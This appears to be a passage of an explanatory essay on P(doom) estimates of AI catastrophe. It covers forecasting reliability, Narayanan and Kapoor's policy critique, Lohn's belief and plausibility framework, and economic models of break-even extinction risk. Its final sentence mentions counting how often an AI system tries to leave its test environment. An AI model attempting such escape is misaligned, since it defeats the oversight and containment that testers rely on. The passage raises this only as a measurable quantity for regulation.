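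A good record on ForecastBench doesn't remove these doubts, because none of its questions resembles a catastrophe in 2050. According to Alexander, AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it in about 2025. Newer models have probably improved, but the institute was still working on a better test in November 2026.

One clear advantage of AIRO over a panel of people is that models don't get tired. It also covers smaller disasters, such as AI incidents that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion of damage, and those forecasts may be easier to check. Researchers could also cheaply repeat the experiment that moved the public's answer from 2% to 1 in 30 million, by asking the same models for percentages in some runs and odds in others. If the models' answers moved nearly as much, their 6% estimate would deserve very little weight.

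## Is a single probability the right way to express this uncertainty?

If a change of wording can move people's answers by a factor of 600,000, perhaps governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach that conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to researchers making forecasts or companies using them, but they think a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so, and that a probability alone isn't enough. For example, if officials stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the people who rely on those models would be worse off, and hearing that experts said 10% wouldn't explain to them why the restriction was justified.

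Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's track record. They think AI extinction has no similar past cases. For asteroids, there is a reliable theory. Scientists can work out how often large ones strike from thousands of small impacts, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it, so only the forecaster's track record is left to justify the probability.

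A forecaster can habitually exaggerate small risks without it showing in their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the questions cover events of every probability, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Roughly a thousand would be enough if both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events less than 1% likely, but those events would still be very unlike extinction.

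Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They think a techno-optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

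Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The percentage makes a guess sound like a measurement, so the public trusts the speaker's reputation. Averaging many guesses only produces another guess. Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some help people decide, but others are small talk or a way to win attention. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built his reputation by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

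Both writers worry about distraction. Harford thinks AI companies have drawn attention away from dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Shendruk is more concerned about harm AI is already doing, such as a scam in which deepfakes of Canada's prime minister helped cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

The distraction argument applies more to the warning that AI could kill everyone than to the number attached to it, because the warning would compete for attention just as well without a percentage. Anyone who thinks pandemics deserve more attention than AI is comparing two risks, which is hard to do without some idea of how likely each one is.

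### Doing without the number

Ezra Karger argued in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already depend on unstated forecasts. Researchers have collected professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth since the 1960s, and he would like a similar long record of how beliefs about existential risk change. The comparison is imperfect, because economists can soon check inflation forecasts against actual inflation. Karger also concedes that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful than there is for, say, weather forecasts, and that researchers don't know how to elicit good probabilities for very unlikely events.

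Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports his main point. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast without a number. A reader commenting under the essay asks how they can be confident if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". The reader replies that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Measures that are sensible at zero risk could be far too weak at 10%, so choosing the range of estimates to plan for already involves a judgement about probability.

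Another objection to P(doom) is that it doesn't show how much difference extra safety work would make, which an official deciding whether to fund that work needs to know. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but AI has no such baseline, because getting a system to do what people want is part of both safety work and making a product that sells. Each forecaster therefore has to guess how much safety work would happen anyway.

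### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability of catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The added questions are meant to separate randomness from ignorance, which a single probability mixes together.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Before the die is rolled, three similar questions have different answers:

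| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | One face in six definitely has one | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? | One of the three faces seen so far has one | 1/3 |
| How far is a star still possible? | Only two faces in six definitely lack one | 4/6 |

Lohn calls the first answer belief and the last plausibility. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. With C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't and I for ignorance, the three add up to 1, and

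belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The die is therefore [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] when written as [C, N, I]. An estimate of 25%, the starting median of the concerned group in the 2023 study, could represent very different triplets:

| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

In the first case, the forecaster knows all the equally likely outcomes, and a quarter of them are catastrophic. More research wouldn't help, so a policymaker has to decide whether a one-in-four risk is acceptable. In the second, the forecaster knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available points three to one against catastrophe. A study that added only 0.004 to the evidence for catastrophe would raise the probability from 25% to 62.5%. A policymaker in this case should value research highly and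 avoid irreversible steps while it is under way.

Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned could have the same degree of belief in catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] list the belief that catastrophe will happen, the belief that it won't, and the belief assigned to neither. They give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. People with these views would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Lohn doesn't think this describes the real groups, because their different reference classes gave each group some evidence for its own view.

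The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal because it ignores I, which amounts to assuming that the unseen faces are like the seen ones. Giving each unseen face an even chance of having a star would make the probability 5/12, or about 42%, instead of 1/3. The same even-chance assumption would raise the second triplet's probability from 25% to 50%. Worse, the formula gives a probability of 100% for an expert who has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99]. Asking experts for all three numbers is safer than calculating one from the others.

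### Combining experts who conflict

Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn combines them by multiplying:

Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

There are two popular rules for handling the conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, with no ignorance left. If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% had represented ignorance from the start, the answer would be different again:

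| Treatment of the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is certainty, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty, and both experts used the same evidence | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, lower than either, because it treats the experts as independent witnesses whose strong evidence against catastrophe adds up. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives the 17% in the last row. That is probably the better choice for most AI experts, since they share so many sources.

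Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining experts' views is always right and that some combinations are paradoxical. One expert might be 99% sure that AI will be harmless and give 1% to a permanent dictatorship, while another is 99% sure of extinction and also gives 1% to the dictatorship. Dempster's rule makes the dictatorship certain because it is the only outcome that both consider possible. Yager's rule more sensibly assigns almost all the weight to ignorance.

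People also have much less practice at estimating belief and plausibility than probability. Lohn hadn't seen anyone try the method on AI risk, and admits that both approaches try to "quantify the unknowable". Still, the two extra questions seem worth asking, because the answers would show whether an expert's low number comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger. The rules for combining experts' estimates are harder to recommend, because an analyst could get almost any answer between 3% and 32% by choosing a different rule.

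### Ranges, and numbers with conditions

A range is a more familiar way to express uncertainty. For the die, belief and plausibility can be written as "between 1/6 and 4/6", though Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail once an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgments. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI but preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%.

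A distribution is also problematic because the forecaster has to choose its shape, usually without much reason. A bare range such as "1% to 10%" is ambiguous. It could mean that the forecaster expects to settle somewhere in between after more research, that the answer depends on the definition of doom, or that colleagues disagree. Someone who has to act today still needs one number.

Forecasters can instead give a number and say what would change it. The one behind the first triplet might say "25%, and I don't expect any research to move me much". The one behind the second might say "25%, but a good test of whether advanced AI hides its aims would take me to 60% or 5%". (To be consistent, this person has to see about a 36% chance of the worse result.)

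This conveys most of what Lohn wants to know, and others can check whether the forecaster revises the number after the test. It leaves out ignorance that no planned test would reduce. Conditional forecasts can also be unstable, as they were in the 2023 study. Still, this approach seems the best alternative for most public statements, because it gives people a number to act on and a reason to revise it.

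### When a decision depends on the number

Some decisions require a more precise probability than others. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. In one version, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of immediately killing everyone.

The answer depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 2, welfare per person, in years of today's consumption, is

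W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. Jones sets r at 2%, half of which is the chance of dying each year. The 7 comes from American estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second is what people lose by not being so. Growth can only reduce the second term:

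Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With AI, if people survive: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342

At a 1% risk of extinction, expected welfare with AI is 0.99 × 342, or about 338, so society should build it. At a 10% risk, expected welfare falls to about 308, and society should not build it. The break-even risk is 4.9%, so anyone choosing between these two policies needs to know whether the true risk is above or below that.

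Now suppose AI would also halve the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100. The discount rate falls to 1.5% and welfare with AI rises to 458. Expected welfare is then 453 at a 1% risk and 412 at 10%. Both are well above 325, so the best action is the same under either estimate.

They can also agree not to build AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, with risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. In this model, society should build AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

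| Model | Break-even risk | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion close to 1 | 35% | Build | Build |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | Build | Don't build |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, death rate halves | 29% | Build | Build |
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% | Don't build | Don't build |

Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk is far lower than Jones's, even though they assume faster growth and less risk aversion. The main reason is that they value life much more highly. Their results imply that a year of life in their baseline is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's figure, their break-even risk would be about 16%, and building AI would be worthwhile at a risk of either 1% or 10%. So two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to build AI, because they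 value life differently.

Jones didn't intend to give a precise answer, and the models leave out a lot. They treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, though many people think extinction is much worse. Counting it as worse would lower the limits. The models also compare building AI only with never building it, although society could wait. With a 4% risk, which is under Jones's limit of 4.9%, building AI now gives expected welfare of about 328. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 1%, building it after those ten years gives about 333.

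### Paying to reduce the risk

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much society should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI. This time they set risk aversion at 1, which makes extinction count for less. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever. By the same formula, removing a 1% risk would be worth about 19% of consumption a year. Spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of consumption, so under either estimate, society should spend much more.

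Real programmes don't offer complete safety, and how much they reduce the risk matters more than its starting level. In this model, a programme that cost 0.1% of consumption would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, which is 1/200 of a 1% risk or 1/2,000 of a 10% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should still pay for the programme if it is effective enough, but has to be more confident that it works than someone who puts the risk at 10%.

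Eliezer Yudkowsky has also emphasized changes. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his comment that an earlier post of his was about "fighting for changes in log-odds" and never tried to give an absolute number. How much such a change lowers the risk still depends on the starting level. Halving the odds of doom takes a 50% risk to 33%, a 99% risk to 98%, and a 1% risk to 0.5%.

### Limits from other industries

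Other industries often start from a limit on risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make mitigation compulsory. A 10% risk by 2100 is much lower, at about 0.7% over five years if the risk is steady, so the same limit shouldn't be applied to it. The harms also differ, since IDM was reporting on the Delphi study, whose definition of catastrophe falls far short of extinction.

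Limits on the risk of death are much stricter. In Britain, a hazardous plant may usually expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, which adds up to about 0.7% by 2100. An extinction risk of 1% or 10% by 2100 would exceed that limit, but the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would not. Regulators might reasonably set a lower limit for extinction, because an accident at a plant leaves other people alive.

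Applying such a limit to AI would run into Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant partly from how often valves and pumps have failed. But an AI company could claim a risk of 0.5% and its critics 5%, and neither could prove the other wrong. A regulator could more easily enforce limits on things testers can count, such as how often a system tries to leave its test environment.
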